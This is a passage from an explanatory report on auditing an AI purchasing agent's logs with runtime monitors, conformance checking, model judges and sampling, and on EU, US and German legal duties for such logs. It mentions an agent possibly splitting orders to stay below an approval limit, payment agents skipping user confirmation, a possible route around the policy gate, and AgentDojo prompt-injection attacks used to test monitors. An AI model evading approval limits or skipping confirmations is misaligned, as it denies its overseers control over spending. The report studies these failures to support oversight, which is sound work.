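E4 complied with version 12 of the gate's policy but violated R2 in the company's spending table. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent stayed within its authority has to use the spending table. If the later check reuses the gate's code, it will repeat the gate's mistakes.

Someone who has not read the gate's code should therefore write the later check from the table. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for building tests of agents, takes a similar precaution. It derives checks from a written procedure and has a language model independently write a formal description of the same procedure. If two independent translations disagree, at least one is wrong.

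The auditor should apply the limits that were in force when the agent acted. Suppose the finance director lowers R1's limit to €15,000 at noon on Tuesday. The gate permits E2 at 11:59 and the ERP system stores it at 12:01. Using the time of the permission would be fairest, because neither the agent nor the gate could have followed a limit that did not yet exist. Whichever time the company chooses, it should record that choice before a dispute arises.

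When a limit changes, the running total should still include earlier amounts, because otherwise the agent would get a fresh allowance whenever someone changed the policy. Suppose R2's limit falls from €50,000 to €30,000 on Wednesday, after the agent has already added €37,000 for supplier A. The €37,000 remains permitted because it was within the limit at the time, but any further increase on Thursday would break the new limit.

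### Monitors for rules about time and order

Runtime verification, a field of computer science, has general tools for such checks. A monitor is a program that reads events in order, tracks what matters for a rule and gives a verdict after each event. It can run beside a live agent or read a finished log. The rules are usually written in temporal logic, a formal language with expressions such as "always", "eventually" and "once in the past".

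Simple temporal logic is enough for a rule such as "an approval for this order came before the change". It is not enough for R2, because it deals only in true and false statements and cannot add up amounts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, recommends a richer logic for measures over a rolling period. Metric first-order temporal logic is one such language. "Metric" means that a rule can include time limits, and "first-order" means that it can refer to particular suppliers or orders. With sums added, R2 could look like this in the notation of MonPoly, an established monitor:

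```
(t <- SUM x; s
   (ONCE[0,168) unapproved_increase(s, n, x)))
AND t > 50000
```

ONCE[0,168) collects the increases from the last 168 hours. SUM adds the amounts x for each supplier s, and the monitor raises an alarm if the total t exceeds 50,000. Each change has its own number, n. Without it, the monitor would count two equal increases for the same supplier as one.

The example adapts a rule that flags three or more operations of a device within six hours, from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran MonPoly on public collections of recorded agent runs. One collection, STAC, contains attacks whose steps look harmless individually. In another, AgentDojo, instructions hidden in emails and other content are meant to divert the agent from its task. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval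 before one kind of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment.

| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
| --- | --- |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The AgentDojo runs in the table come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Two other monitors, one with a mathematically proven algorithm, flagged the same number of STAC attacks, so a programming error is unlikely to have caused the false alarms. A more likely cause is that none of the 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs included an explicit approval, so the rule "a payment needs an earlier approval" flagged every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. R1 would fail in the same way if the manufacturer's log left out amounts and approvals, because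 the monitor could only flag every order increase.

More specific rules did better when the recordings contained the facts needed to check them. Kekatos and colleagues changed the payment rule so that it flagged a transfer only if the recipient had not appeared in the earlier account data. False alarms on harmless banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but in a larger set of 700, from many models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

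An approval field is also useless if nobody has a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start, and the agent then works alone. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of the recordings, the user gave explicit permission before a change.

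None of the attack collections had real timestamps, so the researchers tested time limits on short logs they wrote themselves. With a 24-hour limit, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged one after 48 hours. This shows that the language can express such rules, but it doesn't measure how many real breaches they would catch.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on the input the company gives it. Ferrando proves that if two histories produce the same input but require different verdicts, no monitor with that input can always be right. This extends the missing-field result from single records to whole histories. Filtering can cause the problem without anyone noticing. For example, if a rule accepts only approvals from the last six events, removing routine status messages to save space can bring an old approval back within the limit. Setting the limit in hours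 instead of events avoids this.

Checks on sequence matter because agents often get the right result without following the required steps in order. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on arithmetic tasks with prescribed sequences of tool calls. The models met 86% to 98% of the requirements on how often to call each tool, but only 11% to 69% of those on the overall sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of runs but met only 15% of the sequence requirements. This was partly because models ran steps in parallel that should have run one after another. Because the tasks were artificial, these rates may not carry over to purchasing, but a correct purchase order in the ERP system is weak evidence that the approval came first.

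### Replaying the log against a prescribed process

Companies were comparing their records with prescribed procedures long before language-model agents existed. Process mining uses the event logs of business software to study how work is actually done, and conformance checking is the part of process mining that looks for departures from the prescribed process. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main families of methods. One tests explicit rules, such as "an acknowledgement always follows a change". The others are token replay and alignments.

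Suppose the manufacturer prescribes four steps for a large increase: request, approval, change and acknowledgement. Token replay checks the log against these steps by tracking tokens between them. A token starts before the first step. Each recorded step consumes the token before it and produces a new one after it, ready for the next step. At the end, the program consumes the token after the last step. If a recorded step has no token to consume, the program adds one and counts it as missing. Any token left over at the end counts as remaining.

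The resulting score is called fitness. Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption*, give the standard formula:

f = ½ (1 − m/c) + ½ (1 − r/p)

The letters m, c, r and p stand for the numbers of missing, consumed, remaining and produced tokens. Now suppose the agent skips the approval:

1. The starting token counts as produced, a convention that *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) also follows. The request consumes it and produces a token in front of the approval.
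2. The change finds no token in front of it. The program adds a missing one, and the change consumes it and produces another.
3. The acknowledgement consumes that token and produces the last one, which the program consumes at the end.
4. The token in front of the approval remains.

The replay produced four tokens and consumed four, with one missing and one remaining, so the fitness is ½ (1 − ¼) + ½ (1 − ¼) = 0.75.

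| Recorded steps | p and c | m and r | Fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four in order | 5 each | 0 each | 1.00 |
| No approval | 4 each | 1 each | 0.75 |
| No acknowledgement | 4 each | 1 each | 0.75 |
| Approval after the change | 5 each | 1 each | 0.80 |

A missing approval and a missing acknowledgement both score 0.75, although the first breaks R1 and the second may only mean that the supplier was slow. An approval that comes after the change scores higher than no approval, even though R1 requires approval beforehand.

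A skipped step is even harder to notice from the fitness score when the process is longer. If the agent skips one of n steps, the fitness is 1 − 1/n, or 0.95 for a 20-step process. If the agent skips the approval in one of 100 four-step orders, the fitness of the whole log is about 0.998. A manager who sees 99.8% on a dashboard might reasonably assume that nothing serious happened.

Alignments find the permitted sequence closest to the recorded one and count the differences. For the skipped approval, the program matches three steps and marks one as missing. The usual score is 1 minus the number of differences divided by the largest possible number, which is seven if all three recorded steps count as extra and all four prescribed steps as missing. The score here is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. The company can give a missing approval more weight, but then the score depends on a number somebody chose.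 It is better to check a decisive step with a separate yes-or-no rule and reserve the scores for finding where a process often goes wrong.

These methods don't check amounts unless someone adds them. For example, a log with a request, an approval for €2,600, a change of €26,000 and an acknowledgement still has a fitness of 1. Rehse and colleagues report that researchers have extended conformance checking to data and to the people responsible for each step. But they say it usually focuses on the order of steps, and that this is one reason few companies use it.

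Conformance checking can also work between companies that do not want to show each other their records. Rodríguez-Flores and colleagues replay the log in encrypted form, so a company can compare its log with another company's process model without revealing the log to that company. Supplier A could use this to check whether its orders were handled according to an agreed procedure. The researchers have tried the method only on an artificial log.

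### A skipped confirmation in payment agents

Huang, Chua and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, applied a score of this type to agents that handle payments. They tested 18 models in 90,000 runs and checked each handover between agents against the prescribed sequence. The sequence for a payment had ten handovers, including one back to the user to confirm the payment before it went through.

Ten of the 18 models skipped this confirmation in some runs when the user gave a direct instruction such as "Process my payment", apparently because they treated the instruction as sufficient confirmation. Each of these runs contained eight of the ten prescribed handovers and no others, which gave 80% recall, 100% precision and a combined score of 88.9%. The payment still succeeded, so the usual measure of success did not show the omission.

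Huang and colleagues call the skipping systematic, and the affected runs did all follow the same shortcut, but for most of these models skipping was rare. GPT-4.1 averaged 99.96% on payments. If each affected run lost 11.1 points, only four or five of its 1,250 payment runs were affected. A reader could easily miss the problem in an average so close to 100%, but a count of payments made without confirmation would have shown it at once.

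### Rules that need judgement

Code cannot check whether the agent ordered "no more than the factory reasonably needs", or whether its message to a supplier was misleading. Kekatos and colleagues ran their five rules on R-Judge, a collection of records where much of the harm is in what the messages say, such as bad advice. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they are of little use for such cases.

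A company can instead use a language model to judge finished logs. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's standing instructions and has several model judges score the recorded run. This could help with instructions that nobody has turned into code. But if the manufacturer enforces R2 only in the gate and leaves it out of the instructions, AgentPex would have no such rule to check. AgentPex also combines the judges' scores into one, which can hide a decisive failure just as fitness can.

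Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of checking an agent's answers to questions about software. A mechanical rule checked whether every name and number in an answer had appeared in the results of the agent's tools. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the whole record and decided whether it supported every factual statement. The two agreed on 77.6% of the records, which is a reason for caution.

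This sounds better than it is, because both rejected most answers. The rule accepted 20.9% and the judge 6.4%. Two judges who accepted answers at random at these rates would agree on 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936, or about 75%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treated passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient for accepting an answer. Their figures do not fit this. If the judge had accepted only answers that passed the rule, it would have agreed with the rule on 85.5% of the records. The actual agreement was 77.6%, which implies that more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule.

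These figures also don't show how often the judge was wrong, because nobody compared its verdicts with careful human ones. The rule can't replace those human verdicts, because it accepts any answer without names or numbers, including a refusal to answer. The Hearsay study tested model readers against known facts and found high error rates, but their task was to spot altered records, which is a different task from the judge's.

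Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 order changes are unreasonable, and the judge catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the 990 reasonable ones. It will flag about 59 changes, of which only nine are unreasonable. A buyer can review 59 changes, so the judge is useful for choosing which ones to check, but the company should not record the judge's output as a verdict.

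Before relying on a judge, the manufacturer should ask experienced buyers to label a set of past orders, then count the judge's missed violations and false alarms separately. In this example, a random set of 200 orders would contain about two unreasonable ones, which is too few to measure misses, so the buyers need to add known bad cases. The manufacturer should also record the judge's model version and exact instructions, and repeat the test when either changes.

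### When to check only a sample

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* does not cover sampling. The manufacturer does not need it for R1 to R4, because a program can check every record in seconds. Sampling makes sense for checks that take a person's time, such as asking a supplier what it received or deciding whether an order was reasonable.

A sample can disprove a claim that all actions stayed within the boundaries, because one violation is enough, but it cannot fully prove the claim. If a random sample of 300 order changes contains no violations, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce such a sample only about 5% of the time. Among 10,000 changes a year, that could still mean nearly 100 violations. The auditor can report this upper limit, which is more honest than reporting only "no violations found".

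How the auditor draws the sample matters as much as its size. The auditor should draw it from the ERP system's history, because E5 can never appear in a sample from the agent's log. A sample of single orders can't test R2, because E1, E2 and E4 each look fine alone. The auditor should instead pick a supplier and a week and examine all the increases together. It also makes sense to check every very large order and sample only the rest.

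### When breaches should lead to a new limit

A breach doesn't necessarily mean that the limit is wrong, and a different limit would not have helped in any of these three cases. E4 got through because the gate did not apply R2, so the remedy is version 13 of the policy. If E5 came from the agent, the manufacturer has to close the route around the gate. If R4 is undecidable for E3, the log needs more fields.

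The three increases for supplier A need a closer look because they came within four days and were each between €17,000 and €19,000, just below R1's limit. The agent might have been splitting one large purchase to avoid asking a buyer, or it might have been responding to three real changes in the production plan. The context field shows what the agent had read before each increase. If the plan already showed on Monday that the factory needed the full €54,000 worth of parts, splitting is more likely. The manufacturer could then add a rule that treats all increases for the same component and delivery date as one order.

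If buyers approve nearly every request that the gate escalates, the limit may be too low. When the company tests a higher limit on past records, the finance director should compare how many escalations it avoids with how much more money it puts at risk. Raising R2 to €60,000 would have let E4 pass without a buyer, but it would also let the agent commit about €3.1 million a year to each supplier without approval, up from €2.6 million now. Lowering R1 to €15,000 would have sent E1, E2 and E4 to a buyer. Enforcing the existing R2 would have sent only E4, catching this week's breach with the least extra work.

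A new limit should apply only to later actions. If the manufacturer raises R2 to €60,000 the next week, the verdict on E4 remains "violates", and the record of the change should name E4 as one of the reasons for it. The finance director should also see the number of breaches before and after the change, with each period counted under both the old and new limits. Otherwise breaches could appear to fall only because the company had redefined them.

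## What do laws and standards require?

The manufacturer has so far chosen its own log fields, storage and retention period, but the law limits some of these choices. Proposals for agent logs often cite the EU's AI Act, but its logging duties don't apply yet and probably won't cover an agent that only changes orders and routes. Older rules on spending controls, accounting records and personal data already apply to many of the records in these logs.

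### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on a system's purpose. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after selling it and the deployer monitor it in use.

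The article specifies exact log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in camera footage. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Other high-risk systems need only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".

Articles 19 and 26(6) cover storage. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws can change the period, and financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

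Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. If a vendor hosts the agent and its log, the vendor has to keep that log, and the manufacturer has to keep only the copies it holds. After six months, the vendor might delete records that the manufacturer still needs. Six months would have been long enough to cover the 84 days before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal, but not to answer an auditor's question in February about an order from the previous March.

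### Is the purchasing agent a high-risk system?

A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the main areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

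Buying components and booking freight are not on that list, and the agent is unlikely to be a safety component either. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to its introduction, a system has no safety function if it serves only purposes such as automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency. The definition still includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, which might happen if the agent sends the wrong goods by an unrefrigerated lane. But the agent would also have to be a component of a product under EU safety law, and it isn't part of the adhesive or any other product.

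The amendment also has a code for "Agentic AI" in a list for organizations that assess AI systems. The list describes which technologies an assessor is qualified to handle, so it doesn't make agents high-risk.

A small addition to the agent's work could change the answer.

| Use of the agent | High-risk? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increases an order or changes a lane, as in E1 to E4 | No | Annex III does not list it |
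| Assigns loads to drivers according to their past behavior | Yes | Employment |
| Rates how well buyers do their jobs | Yes | Employment |
| Scores the credit of a supplier who is a sole trader | Possibly | Creditworthiness of individuals |
| Acts as a safety component in a gas or electricity supply | Yes | Critical infrastructure |

The National Law Review also lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses. An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk category if its provider documents that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and rating drivers or buyers would usually involve profiling.

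Software that reviews the log could be high-risk even when the agent is not. A model that searches for breaches by the agent is outside Annex III, but one that ranks buyers by how carefully they approve orders would be evaluating workers, which Annex III covers. The manufacturer would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the ranking model. If the vendor had sold the software only for checking agents, using it to rank buyers would also make the manufacturer its provider, with a provider's duties.

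### When the duties begin

The logging duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk through product safety law. The amendment postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, because technical standards and the European Union's national supervisory authorities were not ready. Sharif's draft log format, from March 2026, still gives the old August 2026 date.

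Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor has sold one unit by then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. An agent for rating drivers that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without an Article 12 log. But vendors of agents often replace the underlying language model, and the amendment doesn't specify whether this counts as a significant design change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

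### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 does not require hashes, signatures, anchors or write-once storage, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy with the new dates, shows that the amendment did not add them. A provider whose system logs to an ordinary, editable file could therefore comply with the wording, though a regulator might object that such a log gives little traceability. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't mention logs and would not cover changes to E2 by the manufacturer's own staff.

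Sharif presents Article 12 as stricter than it is. His draft includes a requirement that logging follow recognized standards, which was in the Commission's 2021 proposal but not in the final Act. He also presents recording each period of use as a general duty, although the Act requires this only for remote biometric identification.

Article 12 also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out. A high-risk freight agent's log could well satisfy Article 12 and still lack the goods class and lane type needed to check R4.

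*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a broader reading, in which logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. Logging these too is sound advice for a company, since the main open question about E5 is whether the agent or a buyer acted. The paper's reading is less convincing as a description of the law. The Act requires the names of the people who check results only in biometric logs, which suggests that its drafters listed such details where they wanted them.

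### Standards that are still drafts

Technical standards should eventually make Article 12 more specific. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on AI system logging, describes common logging capabilities and an information model (a shared structure for recorded events). It is designed for companies that also have a process for managing risk. prEN 18229-1, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

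Neither had appeared as a finished standard by September 2026, so a company should check the ISO and CEN catalogues for updates before it designs a log around either text. If the European Commission lists a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act. An ISO standard has this effect only if the European bodies adopt it and the Commission lists it.

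The IETF drafts have even less legal weight. AIMS, the working-group draft on agents' identity and permissions, states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains that such a "MUST" applies to software presented as following the draft, but does not create a legal duty. The manufacturer could make the requirement binding on a vendor if their contract required compliance with a specific version of the draft.

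### Controls on spending and financial reporting

US law requires listed companies to control their spending, whether a person or a program does the buying. If the manufacturer had shares or bonds registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Securities Exchange Act would require it to keep accurate and reasonably detailed records of its transactions. It would also need accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions take place "in accordance with management's general or specific authorization".

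The manufacturer's limits fit this wording well. R1 and R2 give the agent a general authorization to increase orders, and a buyer's approval of one larger order is a specific authorization, but E4 had neither. The same provision requires companies to compare their recorded assets with their actual assets at reasonable intervals and act on any differences.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the management of a listed company must also assess its internal control over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor gives a separate opinion. A change to an order can affect a later entry in the accounts. Many companies pay an invoice only if it matches the order and the goods received, so an agent that can increase an order can also make a higher invoice look correct. The auditor may therefore want to test the gate and find out who can change its limits. An auditor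 who relies on the agent's log as evidence would also have to test whether it is complete, which would bring up E5.

An agent can breach a spending limit without making the accounts wrong. If supplier A delivers the extra units in E4 and the manufacturer records the invoice properly, the accounts are accurate. Management would be more concerned that the gate ignored R2 for every supplier.

These rules do not specify how to protect logs either. In 2024, a federal judge in New York rejected the SEC's attempt to treat cybersecurity controls at SolarWinds, a software company, as internal accounting controls. The decision suggests that the accounting-controls requirement covers the manufacturer's spending limits more clearly than the security of its log server.

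### How long to keep accounting records

Accounting and tax laws usually set longer retention periods than the AI Act. If the manufacturer is German, the law requires it to keep business letters for six years, the documents behind its accounting entries (such as invoices) for eight, and its books and annual accounts for ten. These periods start at the end of the calendar year. An order change that the agent sends to a supplier counts as a business letter, so deleting it after six months would be unlawful.

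The decision log is harder to classify. An internal record of why the agent raised an order is neither an invoice nor a letter, but a tax auditor may need it to understand either. The simplest approach is to keep the amount, approval and result of the rule check for as long as the documents for the same order are kept, and to keep debugging data for less time.

German tax law also forbids changing an entry so that its original content can no longer be determined, or so that it is unclear whether the change was made later. If E2 is part of the tax records, changing €19,000 to €9,000 without keeping the old figure would break this rule. The company may choose how to comply, but a hash chain alone would not be enough, because it doesn't keep the old figure.

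### Limits on keeping personal data

Under the GDPR, a company may keep data that identify a person only for as long as its purpose requires, so it cannot solve the retention problem by keeping everything forever. Order quantities and a supplier company's name are usually not personal data, but a buyer's name in an approval and an email from a supplier's salesperson are.

The GDPR allows a company to refuse a request to erase personal data when another law requires it to keep the data, or when it needs the data for a legal claim. If the buyer who approved an order leaves the company and asks it to delete her name, the manufacturer can probably keep her name in an approval that accounting law requires it to retain. It would have a weaker case for keeping her unrelated chat messages with the agent in the same archive.

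The AI Act's two six-month minimums for keeping logs apply only where data protection law does not provide otherwise. The Act requires logs of remote biometric identification to identify the people who checked the results, so Sharif is wrong to claim that its record-keeping rules never require personal data.

The manufacturer should therefore set a retention period for each kind of content before it turns on write-once storage, because it may be unable to delete a single email afterwards. Encrypting each payload under its own key, as described earlier, would let the manufacturer make that email unreadable without changing the rest of the log. White & Case reports that proposed EU changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

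### A comparison with US brokers

SEC Rule 17a-4, which applies to US securities brokers and dealers, is much more specific about storage than the AI Act. The manufacturer doesn't have to follow it, but the rule is an example of a detailed legal requirement for trustworthy records.

Until 2023, brokers that kept electronic records had to use write-once storage. They can now use a complete, time-stamped audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it. It must also allow someone to re-create the original record. Here is how the two options would work if someone tried to change E2 from €19,000 to €9,000, with a bare hash chain for comparison.

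| Storage | Result of the attempted change | Would it satisfy the rule's storage test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write-once | The storage refuses the edit, so any correction has to be a new record | Yes |
| Audit trail | The current amount becomes €9,000, and the trail keeps €19,000, the time and the user | Yes, if the trail is complete and protected |
| Hash chain in an ordinary file | A check can reveal the edit, but the original amount may be lost | No |

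The hash chain fails because the rule requires the original record to survive. An ERP system's change history comes closer to the audit-trail option if the system's administrator cannot erase it. The rule also requires brokers to keep a backup or take similar precautions, and to check automatically that their storage process is complete and accurate. Brokers must keep most records for three or six years, depending on the type, and must keep them easy to access for the first two.

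Storage rules still do not help with a record that never reaches the archive. In December 2021, the SEC announced that J.P. Morgan Securities would pay $125 million because employees had discussed business in personal texts, WhatsApp messages and emails that the firm did not preserve. Those messages resemble E5 because the fault lay in failing to capture them, not in how the firm stored its other records. The case also shows that a regulator can punish a firm for missing records without proving that they contained anything improper.

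### Voluntary schemes and industry standards

Customers and insurers may ask for tamper-evident logs before any law requires them. Brian Kuan, author of the halo-record logging package, told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs, and that insurers are starting to ask similar questions. Kuan has a commercial interest in such requirements, so buyers should check the current text of AIUC-1 rather than rely on his summary. Using his package does not earn a company any certificate.

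The voluntary 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends logs that include each tool call's parameters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, also recommends logging the arguments that determine an action's effect. For the manufacturer, those arguments would include the new order quantity.

Contracts normally require companies that handle payment card data to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. It requires them to keep audit logs for at least twelve months and to use software that raises an alert if someone changes existing log data. These requirements come closer to requiring tamper evidence than anything in Article 12 does, but they would apply to a purchasing agent only if it or its systems handled card data.

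### Requirements compared

| Source | Whom it binds | What it requires | Retention | Status or date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logging that gives suitable traceability | Covered by Articles 19 and 26(6) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keeping the logs they control | At least six months | Same dates |
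| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keeping the logs they control | At least six months | Same dates |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Nobody by themselves | Draft rules for logging, and in prEN 18229-1 also for transparency and oversight | Depends on the final texts | Drafts in September 2026 |
| Sharif's IETF draft | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Hash-chained records | Recommends 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others | Work in progress; expiry date 29 September 2026 |
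| US Securities Exchange Act and Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies with SEC-registered securities | Accurate books, authorized transactions and a yearly assessment of controls | Varies by record | In force |
| German accounting and tax law | Businesses that must keep books in Germany | Original content that stays identifiable | Six, eight or ten years | In force |
| GDPR | Organizations that handle personal data within its scope | No identifiable data beyond what the purpose needs | No fixed period | In force; changes under negotiation |
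| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US securities brokers and dealers | Write-once storage or an audit trail that can re-create the original | Three or six years for most records | In force; audit-trail option since 2023 |
| PCI DSS | Companies that handle card data, usually by contract | Alerts when someone changes existing log data | At least 12 months | In use |
| AIUC-1 | Companies that seek certification | Tamper-evident runtime logs, according to Kuan | Check the current text | Voluntary |
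| Singapore Consensus | Nobody | Records from which authorized parties can reconstruct an agent's actions | No fixed period | Voluntary; July 2026 |

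## Who answers for a breach that the log shows?

Proving that the agent broke a limit does not settle who has to pay for the consequences. Nian and colleagues' audit result has one entry for whether an action complied and another for the component, or chain of components, responsible for it. Since a component cannot pay damages, a dispute also requires a finding about which company or person is legally responsible. A log can help establish the breach and its cause, but legal responsibility also depends on contracts and laws.

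### Tracing the cause of the spoiled adhesive

Suppose the adhesive from E3 arrives spoiled because lane L-48 had no refrigeration. In that case, the agent broke R4, even though its log lists the lane as refrigerated and the gate's verdict as "allow". Proof of the breach comes from outside the log, for example a temperature sensor in the truck. The manufacturer can then compare its records with the possible causes.

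| Possible cause | What the records would show |
| --- | --- |
| The model | The lane table listed L-48 as unrefrigerated, and the model proposed it anyway |
| The input data | The saved lane table wrongly listed L-48 as refrigerated |
| The configured limit | The facts were correct, but the gate's policy lacked R4 or did not apply it to adhesives |
| The absent approval | Nobody requested or gave one |
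| The carrier | The carrier confirmed refrigerated transport but used an ordinary truck |

An error by the model alone would not explain the damage, because a working gate with correct facts would have blocked the re-route. The manufacturer would also have to look for a fault in the gate.

If the lane table was wrong, the next question is who supplied it. The manufacturer may have a claim against the carrier if the carrier sent the wrong entry, but not if one of the manufacturer's own employees mistyped the entry.

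None of the four limits required approval for E3, so the missing approval was not a cause of the breach. No buyer had a duty to check this shipment, and the log should show that clearly before anyone blames a buyer.

A breach is harder to trace when agents delegate work. Nian and colleagues describe a log that names the agent that called an outside service but omits the agent that assigned the task. If a separate freight agent had booked L-48, such a log would make the freight agent look like the only source of the mistake.

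Even a complete chain of causes does not determine liability. The first carrier's delay was a factual cause of the damage, because without it the adhesive would have stayed on its original lane. But a court would hardly make that carrier pay for someone else's choice of an unrefrigerated one. Factual and legal causation are among the subjects of a 2026 statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, according to 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*. The statement is not binding. Its main conclusion, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarizes it, is that existing contract and tort law will govern most such cases in England. (Tort law covers wrongs such as negligence that do not depend on a contract.)

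### When an automated order binds the company

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a state enacts it. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued in September has no column for this law, so it does not show whether any state has enacted it.

The Model Law treats an automated system as a tool. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the accompanying guide that identifying this person may depend on who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the purchasing agent, that was the manufacturer in all three cases, not the software vendor. An unexpected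 result does not by itself change the attribution. Article 10 adds that a company is not excused from complying with the law merely because it used an automated system.

US law reaches a similar result through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted. Under Maine's version, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* counts automated supply chain procurement among the activities the act covers. The act also lets an individual cancel some transactions after making an error with someone else's system, but that rule would not help a manufacturer whose own agent ordered too much.

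The best-known court decision on such contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded with its own software. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price from. In April 2017, after Quoine had failed to update some of its systems, the exchange's software closed two other customers' positions, buying ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

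The majority held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. The traders had agreed to accept what their programs did, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". To decide whether the trades were void for mistake, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or should have known between writing the program and the trades. The contracts could have failed if he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken party would accept it, and had meant to exploit this, but the court found that he had not. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic contracts*, he would have allowed a court to set aside a contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious, fundamental error.

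Under the majority's reasoning, E4 would probably bind the manufacturer, because the gate's policy left out R2, so the agent stayed within its programmed parameters.

However, the judgment covers only deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, and a language model may not do so. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent cannot show enough intent for a contractual promise. This objection is stronger against an instruction such as "keep the factory supplied" than against an agent with written limits on amounts and suppliers. The Model Law avoids the problem by expressly including non-deterministic systems.

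### May supplier B rely on E5?

Supplier B did not know about R1 when it accepted the order change from the manufacturer's usual account. The change came from the manufacturer whether the agent or a buyer made it, so supplier B can probably rely on the order. Supplier B's claim can therefore be fairly clear even if the verdict on R1 is undecidable.

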